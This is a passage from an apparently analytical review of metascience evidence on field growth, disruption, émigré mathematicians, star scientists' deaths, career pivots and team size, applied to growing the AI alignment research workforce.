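| Average number of subject tags per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Average number of fields in an author's career | 16.9 | 7.9 |

The early papers also combined subjects that were further apart. Papers from the adoption stage, before the field peaked, received the most citations, which may mean they laid the foundations that attracted later researchers. According to the inventory by Wu and colleagues, the journal version of the study also reports that disruption was highest during the creation stage and fell as fields matured.

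If this pattern is general, it fits the alternative explanation Chu and Evans couldn't rule out, that a field's early success both settles its foundations and attracts newcomers.

But the pattern may not be general. Singh and colleagues analysed only 72 of the 175 fields, because they needed at least ten years of data and a single, clear peak. This excluded fields with several waves of interest, which are the most likely to have renewed themselves, so the study is poor evidence that renewal is rare. A field's share of preprints can also fall without the field shrinking. The total number of preprints doubled every six years, so a field whose share halved over six years would still have published as many papers as before.

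The researchers also found that authors in the creation stage were early in their careers. They measured this by a paper's position in its author's list of arXiv preprints, so an established professor who was new to arXiv counted as a beginner. Many fields were young when arXiv was new, which makes this finding less reliable than the findings about subjects.

Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, looked more directly at whether a field's central ideas become fixed. They extracted concepts from the abstracts of about 580,000 physics papers and 2 million social science papers, and linked concepts that appeared in the same abstract. An algorithm then identified each subfield's core, a set of central concepts with many links to one another. They measured churn, which is how much the concepts in the core changed over time.

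Churn fell by 16% to 32% in the physical sciences between 1966 and 2016, and by 18% to 33% in the social sciences between 1993 and 2016. According to the inventory, the journal version gives a smaller decline of about 16% to 17%. The core also became a smaller part of each network, because researchers added specific concepts around it faster than they added central ones. In both the physical and social sciences, a subfield's papers were more disruptive when its core was changing more.

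These results fit the idea that fields become entrenched as they mature. They are based on the words of abstracts, so missing references can't explain the fall in churn. However, as with rankings of the most-cited papers, a steadier core might partly reflect larger numbers. Because the main comparison is between years, it also doesn't separate the effect of growth from that of age.

Subfields with more separate cores, or rival sets of ideas, had less disruptive papers, possibly because they had no common foundation to overturn. A field may therefore have a low disruption score even though its schools use different concepts and disagree about important questions. If alignment is still partly pre-paradigmatic, agreeing on a first set of core concepts would be conceptual progress, even if it later reduced churn.

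### AI research after 2014

AI research is an exception to the general decline. According to Wu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019. The papers' average disruptiveness percentile fell steadily until 2014, then rose sharply as the field adopted deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. AI research was growing rapidly at the time, so growth does not always bring stagnation.

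In economics, papers that used machine learning were more disruptive than those that didn't, and the gap widened after 2010. Disruption also increased in fetal surgery, a young and rapidly developing specialty. In AI and economics, at least, disruption rose as a new method gave researchers a reason to stop citing older work.

Part of the rise in disruption scores in AI could reflect a shift towards citing newer work. Nguyen and Eger found such a shift among researchers on natural language processing. If later authors ignore everything more than a few years old, they will seldom cite a paper's references, and almost any new paper will appear to have displaced the work it cites. The shift may reflect genuine renewal, since deep learning did replace many older techniques. It could also mean that researchers had forgotten earlier ideas that were still useful.

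A rising score also does not rule out the concentration on a few ideas that Lu and colleagues found in computer science from 2017, because a field can score well on the disruption index even if everyone replaces the old work with the same thing.

Other studies in the inventory found that AI research has become less disruptive. A study of AI patents from 1976 to 2020 found a noticeable decline in disruption over the last two decades in nearly all areas of AI. Another group analysed the content of 665,000 AI papers up to 2023, without relying on citations, and concluded that they were becoming less disruptive. A thesis also found that the disruptiveness of AI papers declined in the years before 2020. The exception therefore depends on the publications and measure researchers choose, and the rise in Tang and colleagues' data covers only five years.

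Where AI researchers work may also affect how disruptive their work is. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), also in the inventory, followed 143,000 of them and found that those who moved from universities to companies produced less disruptive work after the move, and that their work became less novel and less cited the longer they stayed. Companies may direct researchers towards products, or they may keep their most original results secret, in which case publications would understate what the researchers achieve. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies, so judging their ideas by their papers involves the same uncertainty.

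## What happens when researchers suddenly arrive or leave

Trends alone can't show whether growth changes a field's ideas, because a breakthrough can both attract newcomers and establish which works researchers treat as central. A sudden change in the number of researchers avoids this problem if its cause is external and unrelated to how promising the field is. For example, when a government collapses or a leading scientist dies, some areas may gain or lose researchers while similar areas stay much the same.

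Economists can then compare the two sets of areas before and after the event. Suppose people in the affected areas go from publishing 1 paper a year to 0.7, while people elsewhere go from 1 to 0.9. Something common to both groups, such as ageing, probably explains a fall of 0.1, and the event explains the other 0.2. This assumes that output would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The comparison also misses any effect that is equal in both groups, so an influx that made everyone slightly more productive would appear to have done nothing.

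### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For more than half a century, Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from Western ones. The authorities opened their foreign mail and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to specialise in different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

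When the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its roughly 12,200 active mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the economists Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose earlier work had overlapped with Soviet specialities with those whose work had not. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so nobody had chosen a speciality in the 1970s or 1980s with this influx in mind.

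The selection effect helped the field because the newcomers were unusually able. They published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans already there. They also brought ideas that Americans lacked. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visiting Soviet mathematician, came from a community that had worked extensively on such problems. The share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled.

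Although this resembles Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which separate groups made different discoveries and then exchanged members, the Americans who should have gained the most from the exchange published less than predicted. The quarter with the greatest overlap published 4,015 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, about 21% fewer than predicted from their earlier careers. The quarter with the least overlap published 1,253 a year, 39% more than predicted.

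A change in the popularity of Soviet-style subjects after the Cold War could have produced the same pattern. Borjas and Doran therefore repeated the analysis, allowing each of 63 fields to change differently from year to year, and found similar losses.

Highly cited papers became rarer too. Among the Americans with the greatest overlap, the expected number of papers in the top 10% by citations fell by nearly a fifth, and the number in the top 5% fell by about 15%. The estimate for the top 1% is also negative but too imprecise to rule out no change. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré produced neither fewer nor more top-5% papers than before. They may have been unusual in other ways, since émigrés did not choose their co-authors at random.

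People early in their careers suffered much of the damage. Americans with less than ten years' experience became far more likely to stop publishing if their work overlapped with Soviet research, while the effect on more experienced people was small. Young mathematicians were also more likely to change institutions if their university hired an émigré, and those who did usually moved to a less prominent one. The losses were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s, probably because few people return to research after several years away.

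Both effects also appeared in the next generation. Students whose adviser was an émigré later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had such an adviser, and the students of Americans with Soviet-style interests published less than before. Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the net effect on students was negative.

### Whether total output rose

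Borjas and Doran also estimated what the output of American mathematics would have been without the influx. The table gives annual averages. Its last row, which isn't in the paper, gives the 95% margin of error implied by the paper's standard errors.

| | Papers, 1992–1999 | Papers, 1992–2008 | Citations to papers from 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 | 38,195 |
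| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 | 36,668 |
| Published by émigrés | 371 | 433 | 2,945 |
| Actual total minus prediction | −236 | +284 | +1,418 |
| Margin of error | ±371 | ±326 | ±4,629 |

None of the actual totals differs from its prediction by a statistically significant amount. Borjas and Doran conclude that émigré papers mainly replaced papers that Americans would otherwise have written, and they find no evidence of a large rise in the total.

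That conclusion is sound but easy to overinterpret. The émigrés published 433 papers a year between 1992 and 2008, so the total would have risen by less than 6% even if they had displaced nobody. The estimated rise of 284 has a margin of error of 326, so the true rise could be zero or more than 433. Only the figures for the 1990s are evidence against every émigré paper being a net addition. The influx was too small to give a useful estimate of λ, the scale exponent, but it provides much better evidence about who gained and who lost.

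Counts of papers and citations are also a poor measure of the value of what was lost. Borjas and Doran point out that a proof stays true for ever, so a dull theorem that nobody published might have become the foundation for an important one. The counts can also miss gains, because a new technique from Moscow could matter for decades without raising the number of papers.

### Why the newcomers displaced people

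American universities created almost no new positions for the émigrés. The number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in PhD-granting departments rose by 2%, from 6,008 in 1990 to 6,147 in 1994, and fell slightly at the leading institutions. Federal funding for university research in mathematics, adjusted for inflation, also declined a little in the 1990s. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused.

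Because there were so few new jobs, hiring an experienced émigré often meant not hiring or keeping someone else. A mathematician who lost a research post might move to a college with more teaching, or to Wall Street, and have less time for research. They would have published less even if the new Soviet ideas had been useful to them.

Competition for jobs can't explain all of the losses, because mathematicians also compete for journal space and readers. Borjas and Doran repeated their comparison in 26 countries. Mathematicians with Soviet-style interests tended to lose more where more émigrés arrived, but also where people published in the same journals as foreigners. In India and the Netherlands, which received only eight and seven émigrés, the loss associated with overlapping research was about as large as in the United States. The pattern is far from uniform, since Japan also received seven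 and shows no such loss. Still, it suggests that a surge of new work can crowd out other work even without competition for jobs.

Jobs and funding in alignment have grown along with the number of researchers, so newcomers are much less likely to push established researchers out of work. That was the most damaging part of the Soviet episode, and it has no close parallel in alignment. Alignment researchers do still compete for attention, because a grant that pays a new researcher's salary doesn't give experienced colleagues more time to read that person's work. The part of the American loss that came from competition for journal space and readers is therefore the better guide to alignment, but Borjas and Doran's data don't show how large it was.

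The job market in alignment would more closely resemble the one in mathematics if funding stopped growing while training programmes kept producing new researchers. What happened in mathematics suggests that the youngest researchers would then be hurt most, and that many of them would leave and not return.

### Crowding out or useful diversification

Some of the displaced Americans changed subject instead of leaving. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran followed the topics of American mathematicians over their careers, treating the ten most common fields in the Soviet Union as Soviet-style. In the 1980s, people whose first paper was in one of those fields had a 30% to 35% chance of writing any later paper outside them, and this rose to about 50% by 2005. For people who had started in other fields, the chance of writing on a Soviet-style topic stayed at about 20% or slightly less.

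Newcomers to the profession also chose Soviet-style fields less often. In 1989, about 33% of new American mathematicians wrote their first paper in one of these fields, but by 2007 only about 22% did. Part of this decline was a worldwide change in fashion, but the American share fell 5.5 percentage points more than the share in other countries, which had received fewer émigrés for their size.

Kitcher's model gives a reason to welcome this, since each extra person adds less to a crowded method. Once the United States had more experts on differential equations, an American could contribute more by working on something else. On this view, the departures spread effort over more problems, and this better division of labour may require some individuals to produce less.

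But the Americans moved for the sake of their own careers, which need not have helped the field. Changing topic also delayed their next papers, and some mathematicians stopped publishing instead of changing topic. Borjas and Doran accept that those who moved may have enriched their new subjects in unmeasured ways, and they don't claim to know whether society gained. The evidence for crowding out is strong for the young people who left research, but for those who changed subject it fits either interpretation.

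Unlike most of their colleagues, the most productive Americans tended to stay in Soviet-style fields, even though changing topic delayed them less than others. Borjas and Doran infer that the new ideas helped this group enough to make up for the extra competition. A large influx may therefore help the few researchers best placed to use the ideas it brings, while making life harder for the majority.

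*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) treats the Soviet collapse as a release of hidden knowledge, and compares areas of theoretical mathematics where Soviet research had been strong with areas where it had been weak. After 1990, citations to earlier Soviet work and the size of research teams both increased more in the areas where Soviet research had been strong. This fits Jones's burden of knowledge, since people who suddenly have more to learn have more reason to work with someone who already knows it. The results are evidence that Americans used the new ideas, although larger teams don't by themselves mean better mathematics.

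Alignment researchers could find it easier than mathematicians to respond to crowding by starting something new, because a growing budget can pay for a neglected research agenda. But they might also feel less pressure to do so. An American mathematician competing with 336 accomplished specialists for a fixed number of posts had a strong reason to leave. In popular parts of alignment, the growing number of jobs protects people from displacement, so they have little reason to move, even if the field would benefit.

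### When a leading scientist dies

The émigrés brought new ideas with them, but in other fields there may be outsiders with new ideas who stay away. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences.

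Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life, they used a search algorithm to find other papers on closely related subjects. They treated each resulting group of papers as a subfield, which typically contained a few dozen papers when the star died. The algorithm compares words and subject headings, so a subfield can include work by people who never met or cited the star. They then compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

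After a death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. An earlier version of the study found that co-authors' papers fell by about 40%, according to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the rise among everyone else made up for their decline within five years. Total output rose by an estimated 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

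The additional papers were unusually influential:

| Citation rank among all papers from the same year | Change in papers by people who had not worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not significant) |
| Between the top 25% and the top 5% | +13% |
| Between the top 5% and the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The new papers mostly came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's established rivals. Most of these scientists already had careers in other areas. They worked on questions central to the subfield but drew on newer research and on literature from outside it. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite such work hardly changed.

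These papers did not score as especially disruptive on Funk and Owen-Smith's index. They seem to have added new approaches without replacing the old ones, a kind of conceptual progress that the index can miss. Azoulay and colleagues describe the process as a series of small revolutions.

### Who may enter, and with which ideas

Very few of the stars could have held rivals back by blocking their grants or papers. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a more highly cited star and by only 4% after the death of a less cited one.

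Some subfields remained hard to enter even after losing a star. Among those whose star had been highly cited, papers by non-collaborators rose by 22% where research had covered loosely related subjects, but by 7% where it was tightly focused. They rose by 14% where few of the star's co-authors sat on NIH panels, and showed no clear rise where more did. Many of these differences are too imprecise to be conclusive, and the subfields may have differed in other ways. The results do fit the idea that a field can become entrenched without anyone intending it, because agreement on questions and methods makes outsiders feel less welcome.

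This doesn't mean science would have been better off without the stars. The researchers who entered a subfield after a star's death did not publish more in total, so their new papers partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The stars had also made large contributions earlier in their careers. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum.

This evidence suggests that the effect of growth on alignment's ideas depends partly on who joins. A hundred new researchers who learn the subject from its leading figures and go on to work with them would be more like the star's co-authors. A hundred experienced biologists, economists or computer scientists who bring their own methods to alignment's main questions would be more like the entrants in the study. The study gives a reason to expect more new ideas from the second group.

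But biomedicine is a mature science with a settled framework, and alignment may still be forming one. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping could be useful in a new field, because shared assumptions let people build on one another's work. The hope of shaping a new field may also encourage someone to risk starting it. An alignment researcher with a strong following could therefore be deterring useful outsiders, giving a scattered community shared assumptions to build on, or both.

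### When money grows along with people

Neither event brought new money into a field. The Soviet émigrés arrived in a discipline with flat funding. After a star's death, NIH grants shifted away from the star's former co-authors, with awards connected to them falling by 23% while those connected to other people rose by 12%. These events are therefore weak evidence about a funding boom, in which more people enter because there is more money to pay them.

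Borjas and Doran's 2015 paper includes a simple model of the difference. Let m be the percentage growth in the number of researchers, s how much researchers benefit from one another's ideas, and a the importance of jobs, equipment and other resources. If resources stay fixed, an additional researcher's productivity changes by about (s − a)·m. If resources grow as fast as the workforce, it changes by s·m.

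Suppose s is 0.1, a is 0.3 and the workforce grows by 10%. An additional researcher's productivity falls by 2% if resources are fixed but rises by 1% if resources also grow by 10%. On this account, American mathematicians suffered because their resources were fixed, and a field with growing budgets could expect a better result. However, the model assumes that the stock of useful ideas grows in proportion to the number of people. If newcomers duplicate existing work or nobody has time to read what they write, s will be smaller, possibly close to zero.

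Extra money also doesn't solve the problem of everyone joining the same area. In a second version of the model, researchers work in different areas, and the productivity of one area relative to another changes by

(v − 1/σ) · (difference in growth between the areas)

where v is the benefit people get from ideas in their own area, and σ (sigma) measures how easily work in one area can substitute for work in another. Total resources don't appear in the formula. If v is 0.1, σ is 4 and one area grows by 10 percentage points more than the other, its researchers become about 1.5% less productive relative to those in the other area, however generous the funding. With a larger v or a larger σ, the popular area could keep up or even pull ahead.

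A funder who pays for many more people to work on alignment's most popular agenda could therefore make each person's work there less valuable, even if no one loses a job.

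## Newcomers, established researchers and small teams

An alignment budget can pay for new researchers, more time and help for existing ones, or reorganizing everyone into different teams. Which option produces the most new ideas depends partly on who tends to have them.

### Newcomers

In physics, newcomers write more disruptive papers than established researchers, according to a study of 647,000 papers from 1893 to 2020 by Liu and colleagues (2026), which Wu and colleagues include in their inventory. Liu and colleagues also found that average disruption had fallen since the 1940s and that physics relied increasingly on established elites.

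A change in who does the work could by itself cause such a fall. Suppose 10% of newcomers' papers are highly disruptive, compared with 4% of everyone else's. If newcomers' share of all papers drops from a half to a fifth, the overall rate drops from 7% to 5.2%, even though neither group's rate has changed. In that case, recruiting newcomers would do less for a field's ideas if established researchers still led most of the work.

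Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020 and counted authors as beginners if they had never published before. Teams with a larger share of beginners wrote more disruptive papers in every decade and in all 19 disciplines, and all-beginner teams wrote the most disruptive ones. But the correlation between the share of beginners and a paper's disruption percentile is only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in that percentile.

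Even this small correlation may partly reflect how beginners cite. Kamal and Baten found that beginners tend to cite less popular papers, which can raise a paper's disruption score without making its ideas more original.

A second measure avoids this problem by using only a paper's own reference list. It checks whether the paper cites journals that are seldom cited together. Beginner-heavy teams cited more unusual combinations, which could mean that they searched more widely or that they didn't yet know which literature mattered.

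Beginner-heavy teams also received fewer citations on average. The exception was their most disruptive papers, among which those with higher disruption scores tended to be cited more. A beginner-heavy team may therefore be riskier than an experienced one, with weaker results on average but some chance of an influential idea.

The beginners in this study differ from many people who join alignment. A machine-learning researcher who switches to alignment after 15 years of publishing would count as a senior author, even if the subject is new to them. The study is more relevant to students and to programmes that train people for their first research job.

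Experienced researchers can also form new teams. Kamal and Baten summarise a study of more than 480,000 physics papers by Zeng and colleagues (2021), which found that "fresh" teams, whose members had not worked together before, were more likely to produce original or multidisciplinary work. If working with new people itself helps, a field could get some of the benefit of newcomers by having its existing members change collaborators. But people may also look for new collaborators because they already have an unusual idea, in which case rearranging teams would achieve less.

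### How research changes over a career

Comparing junior researchers with senior ones is misleading because many people leave research in between. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Publish or Perish*, using 5.6 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009. When they compared authors at different stages without accounting for departures, citations per paper rose early in a career and fell later, but citations fell throughout when they followed the same people over time.

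An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose half of young researchers average 40 citations per paper and the other half average 20. The second group then leaves research, and the average for those who stay falls from 40 to 32.

| | Early career | Late career |
|---|---|---|
| More successful half | 40 | 32 |
| Less successful half | 20 | left research |
| Average of everyone active | 30 | 32 |

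Everyone who stayed now averages a fifth fewer citations per paper, yet the overall average rises from 30 to 32, which makes experience look useful. A funder who moves money from the average senior researcher to the average junior one gets 30 citations per paper instead of 32. The funder would gain only by identifying the juniors who average 40, which is hard to do before they have a record.

After accounting for differences between individuals, papers by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than those by the most experienced, a gap equal to 65% of the average. For last authors, who usually lead the laboratory in biomedicine, the gap was 14 citations, or 48%. Older authors also used fewer new concepts and cited older work from a narrower range of fields. The decline in citations looked much the same when Yu and colleagues accounted for how many papers each person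 was writing, so supervising more students did not seem to explain it.

But the quality of a researcher's best work changed little over a career. Researchers published the most papers 21 to 25 years into their careers, so an experienced scientist's important papers may have appeared among a larger number of routine ones. This matters because conceptual progress probably depends more on a few outstanding papers than on the average paper. The results suggest that young researchers will cite more recent work, but they give little reason to expect that older researchers have run out of important ideas.

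The departures that Yu and colleagues studied add to the selection effect that Ekerdt and Wu measured among people entering research. When a field grows quickly, more of its members are too new for anyone to know whether they will stay and do well. Someone who has worked on alignment for eight years has given some evidence of ability that a new recruit has not yet had time to give, although people also leave for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as pay or the end of a grant.

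Studies that use disruption scores also find a decline with age. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes an analysis of 12.5 million scientists by Cui and colleagues. As scientists' careers progressed, their papers became less disruptive but made more novel connections between separate areas of work. The average age of their references rose by about one month with each career year.

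Departures can't explain the whole pattern. Cui and colleagues found that among 64,385 scientists who had stayed in research for at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper still fell sharply with age in every field. Larrègue and Gingras reply that this shows only that younger researchers cite differently from older ones. Their objection applies to any study that relies on the disruption index alone. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, retested earlier findings with several related measures. They concluded that many results based on the index may mostly reflect how widely a paper's ideas apply, rather than whether it lays new foundations. Academic age was an exception, since all their measures declined with it. These measures still come from citations, so a change in citing habits remains a possible cause.

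A shift from disruption towards novelty is not necessarily a loss. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analysed 41 million papers and found that those with more unusual combinations of references tended to be less disruptive. It gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which founded much of computer science. Its seven references were all standard reading for a young logician, so a measure of unusual combinations would rate it as conventional.

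Li and colleagues also found that new methods were more often disruptive, while new theories were often novel but rarely displaced older ones. Conceptual progress in alignment includes both, so judging senior researchers by disruption alone would undervalue some of their theories. It is uncertain whether senior researchers make more novel connections, though, because Kamal and Baten found the opposite for teams with many senior authors.

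### Changing fields

Researchers who move between fields could combine an experienced researcher's skill with a newcomer's fresh view. The evidence on them looks contradictory, since their work tends to be more disruptive but less successful by other measures.

Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, links changes of topic with more disruptive work. Wu and colleagues cite the study for the idea that disruption scores may be falling because researchers change topic less than they used to.

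Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, followed such moves over whole careers. They measured how the number of fields a scientist has worked in, F, grows with the number of papers, N:

F ∝ N^β

A higher β (beta) means that a scientist keeps entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so his number of fields grew by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled. Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist in physics, had a β of 0.23, which means growth of only about 17% per doubling.

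Lin and colleagues compared 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. They call the quarter with the highest β generalists and the quarter with the lowest β specialists. At every career stage, generalists were more likely than specialists to write a paper in the top 5% by disruption. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to do so as specialists were at the start of theirs.

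Teams with more generalists did better even when they cited the same number of fields as other teams, and papers that cited more fields were less disruptive. Knowing about many fields therefore does not seem to fully explain the generalists' advantage. Lin and colleagues suggest that generalists benefit from repeatedly becoming beginners, because they rely less on the papers they read during their training.

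Generalists also published far fewer papers, so a better chance per paper does not guarantee more breakthroughs per person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialist writes 100 papers, each with a 4% chance of being highly disruptive, and a generalist writes 50 with a 7% chance. The specialist can expect 4 highly disruptive papers and the generalist 3.5, so a funder would need to know the total number of such papers as well as the rate.

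The comparison will also overstate the advantage of changing fields unless it fully accounts for publication dates. The share of generalists among new scientists fell during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined, so generalists in the data are more likely to have worked in earlier decades, when disruption scores were higher for everyone.

### The pivot penalty

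*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that the further a project lies from a researcher's earlier work, the less impact it tends to have. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that this is because people's expertise, reputation and contacts are tied to their old field. Scientists seem to know this, since they avoid large moves even when substantial grants are available for work on a new topic.

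Xiang and colleagues tested whether people could avoid the penalty by changing fields early in their careers. They analysed 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023, 38.5% of which were for a different subject from the applicant's previous degree. After adjusting for grades and other differences, an average-sized move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%, about as much as having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower.

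Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized move were about 11% less likely than others to graduate at any given time. They had about as many publications and citations as other students, but were no more likely to be among the most successful in their year. Moving early therefore did less harm but brought no visible benefit. However, citations in the first years after enrolment are a limited test, because readers can take much longer to discover an unfamiliar idea.

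The benefits of moving and the penalty for it can both be real for several reasons:

- **They concern different outcomes.** Hill and colleagues found a loss of impact, while Lin and colleagues measured disruption. A paper with very few citations can still score highly on disruption.
- **They compare different things.** Lin and colleagues compared people who moved often with people who seldom did. The pivot penalty is about what happens when someone moves further from their own earlier work. People who choose to move repeatedly may be unusually original, and would then do better than specialists even if each move cost them something.
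- **Some movers disappear from the data.** Someone who changes field, fails and leaves research after ten years is not among scientists with 40-year careers. Lin and colleagues' generalists are the ones for whom moving did not end a career.
- **The field may gain more than the person who moves.** Xiang and colleagues mention the physicists who helped launch molecular biology and the psychologists who changed how economists think about decisions. A community can benefit greatly from a few such people even if most movers would have had more success by staying where they were.

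Timing and the reception outsiders get also matter. Researchers who entered a life science field after one of its leading scientists died wrote unusually influential papers, so moving into a field when there is an opening can produce valuable ideas.

People who move into alignment can expect to lose some of the value of their expertise, reputation and contacts. The loss is probably smallest for machine-learning researchers, whose methods and colleagues overlap with much of the field. Biologists and philosophers come from more distant fields, so they are more likely to bring ideas that alignment lacks but less likely to know how to test them or whom to tell about them. If alignment recruits only people who can contribute immediately, it will tend to get people from closely related fields.

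The penalty may also be smaller in alignment than in an established science, because a young field has less literature for a newcomer to learn and fewer people with a long head start. None of these studies measured the penalty in alignment.

Connections with people already in the field could reduce the penalty for changing subject. In the admissions data, the penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who worked in the new subject. The difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance between subjects, but it was on the two others. Applicants with such a recommendation may also have already known the subject. Still, the result suggests that an experienced outsider who joins alignment would do better with an established collaborator than with a grant alone. The outsider also needs enough time, since someone who has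 just changed field will look worse than a specialist for the first year or two, even if the move turns out to be valuable.

Training may affect how willing researchers are to change topics. Among 87,840 scientists whose advisers were known, Lin and colleagues found that those trained by generalists tended to become generalists. The advisers may not have caused this, since students may choose advisers who resemble them. If advisers did cause it, the people who train alignment's newcomers influence both what they work on and how readily they later change topics.

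### Small and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) made the best-known case for small teams in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Smaller teams produced more disruptive work, while larger ones tended to develop existing ideas. Small teams also became less common, but disruption fell over time among teams of every size, so the growth of teams can't explain the whole decline.

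The effect looks much larger than it is because Wu, Wang and Evans mostly reported percentiles. Disruption scores cluster around zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past a large share of the others. The 2001 paper on the human genome has a score of −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%. In Chu and Evans's data, the top 5% starts at 0.0256. If the two sets of papers are similar, nearly 90% of papers fall within a range of about 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1.

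Petersen and colleagues therefore analysed the scores themselves and controlled for other differences between papers. The negative relationship with team size became very small, and turned positive for teams of eight or more. They describe the net effect as too small to matter for policy.

A larger team could get a lower score because of citing habits, even if its ideas are no worse. More authors will later write more papers that cite both the team's paper and its earlier work, and each of those papers raises nⱼ. Differences in reference lists can have a similar effect. The human genome paper had more than 200 authors and 452 references, while Watson and Crick's paper on DNA had two authors and six references, so comparing their scores gives only weak evidence about the effect of team size.

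The reanalysis has limits too, because it left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, as Wu and colleagues point out in their inventory. Short reference lists are common among older disruptive papers, and some of the most important discoveries have more than 1,000 citations. The inventory shares three authors with the 2023 paper on falling disruption that Petersen and colleagues criticise, so those three are not neutral, but the objection is reasonable. The small-team advantage may be larger among exceptional papers than among ordinary ones.

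A team's composition may matter more than its size. Kamal and Baten found that when few members were beginners, large teams were less disruptive than small ones, as usual, but when many were beginners, large teams were nearly as disruptive as small ones. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, found that the best size depends on the discipline. Medium-sized teams did best in physics, and people working alone did best in the humanities. Highly cited authors lowered a team's disruption, while authors with a record of breakthroughs raised it. Alignment includes philosophical arguments and experiments on large models, so no single team size is likely to be best for the whole field.

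### Adding teams or enlarging them

A field can grow by creating new teams or by enlarging existing ones. Members of one team usually share a project, so the same number of new people can try more approaches at once if they form new teams. This is true even if small teams are not inherently better at disruptive work.

Suppose a field has ten teams of three, and each team has a 5% chance of producing a new problem framing in a year, so the field can expect 0.5 new framings a year. Suppose also that a team's chance rises with the square root of its size. The field then recruits another 30 equally able people.

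| How the 30 people join | Teams | Expected new framings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 10 teams of 3 | 0.50 |
| Existing teams double in size | 10 teams of 6 | 0.71 |
| Ten new teams, half of which duplicate existing work | 20 teams of 3 | 0.75 |
| Ten new teams, all with different approaches | 20 teams of 3 | 1.00 |

New teams are clearly better only if they work on something different. If they all join the most popular agenda, the field gets several groups with nearly the same project, like Kitcher's extra crystallographers. Milojević found that large teams covered a narrower range of topics, which suggests that new small teams would bring some variety, but funders and training programmes could still steer them all towards the same agenda.

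Some projects need a large team. If an experiment requires six people, two separate teams of three can't do it. A larger team can also give a newcomer several colleagues to learn from. But it needs more coordination, since six people form 15 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, while two teams of three form only six pairs in total.

Small teams also need people who can lead them. Kamal and Baten found that beginners wrote more disruptive papers when their co-authors had a record of disruptive work, and did better with early-career collaborators than with senior ones. But original people may choose to work together, so assigning a beginner to such a colleague might have less effect. If such assignments do help, the best leaders for new alignment teams may be researchers a few years into their careers who have already produced an unusual idea. A field that doubles in a year will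 have few of them for each newcomer, and leading a team leaves them less time for their own research.

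## How the alignment field has grown

How fast alignment is growing partly determines whether it has enough people to lead new teams. The field appears to have roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 when measured by people, and to have grown fifteenfold when measured by papers. Nearly all these counts cover AI safety, a broader field that also includes work such as protecting models against attackers.

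### Counting people

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates the number of people working on AI safety in full-time equivalents, so two half-time staff count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 2-fold |
| Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 5-fold |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75-fold |

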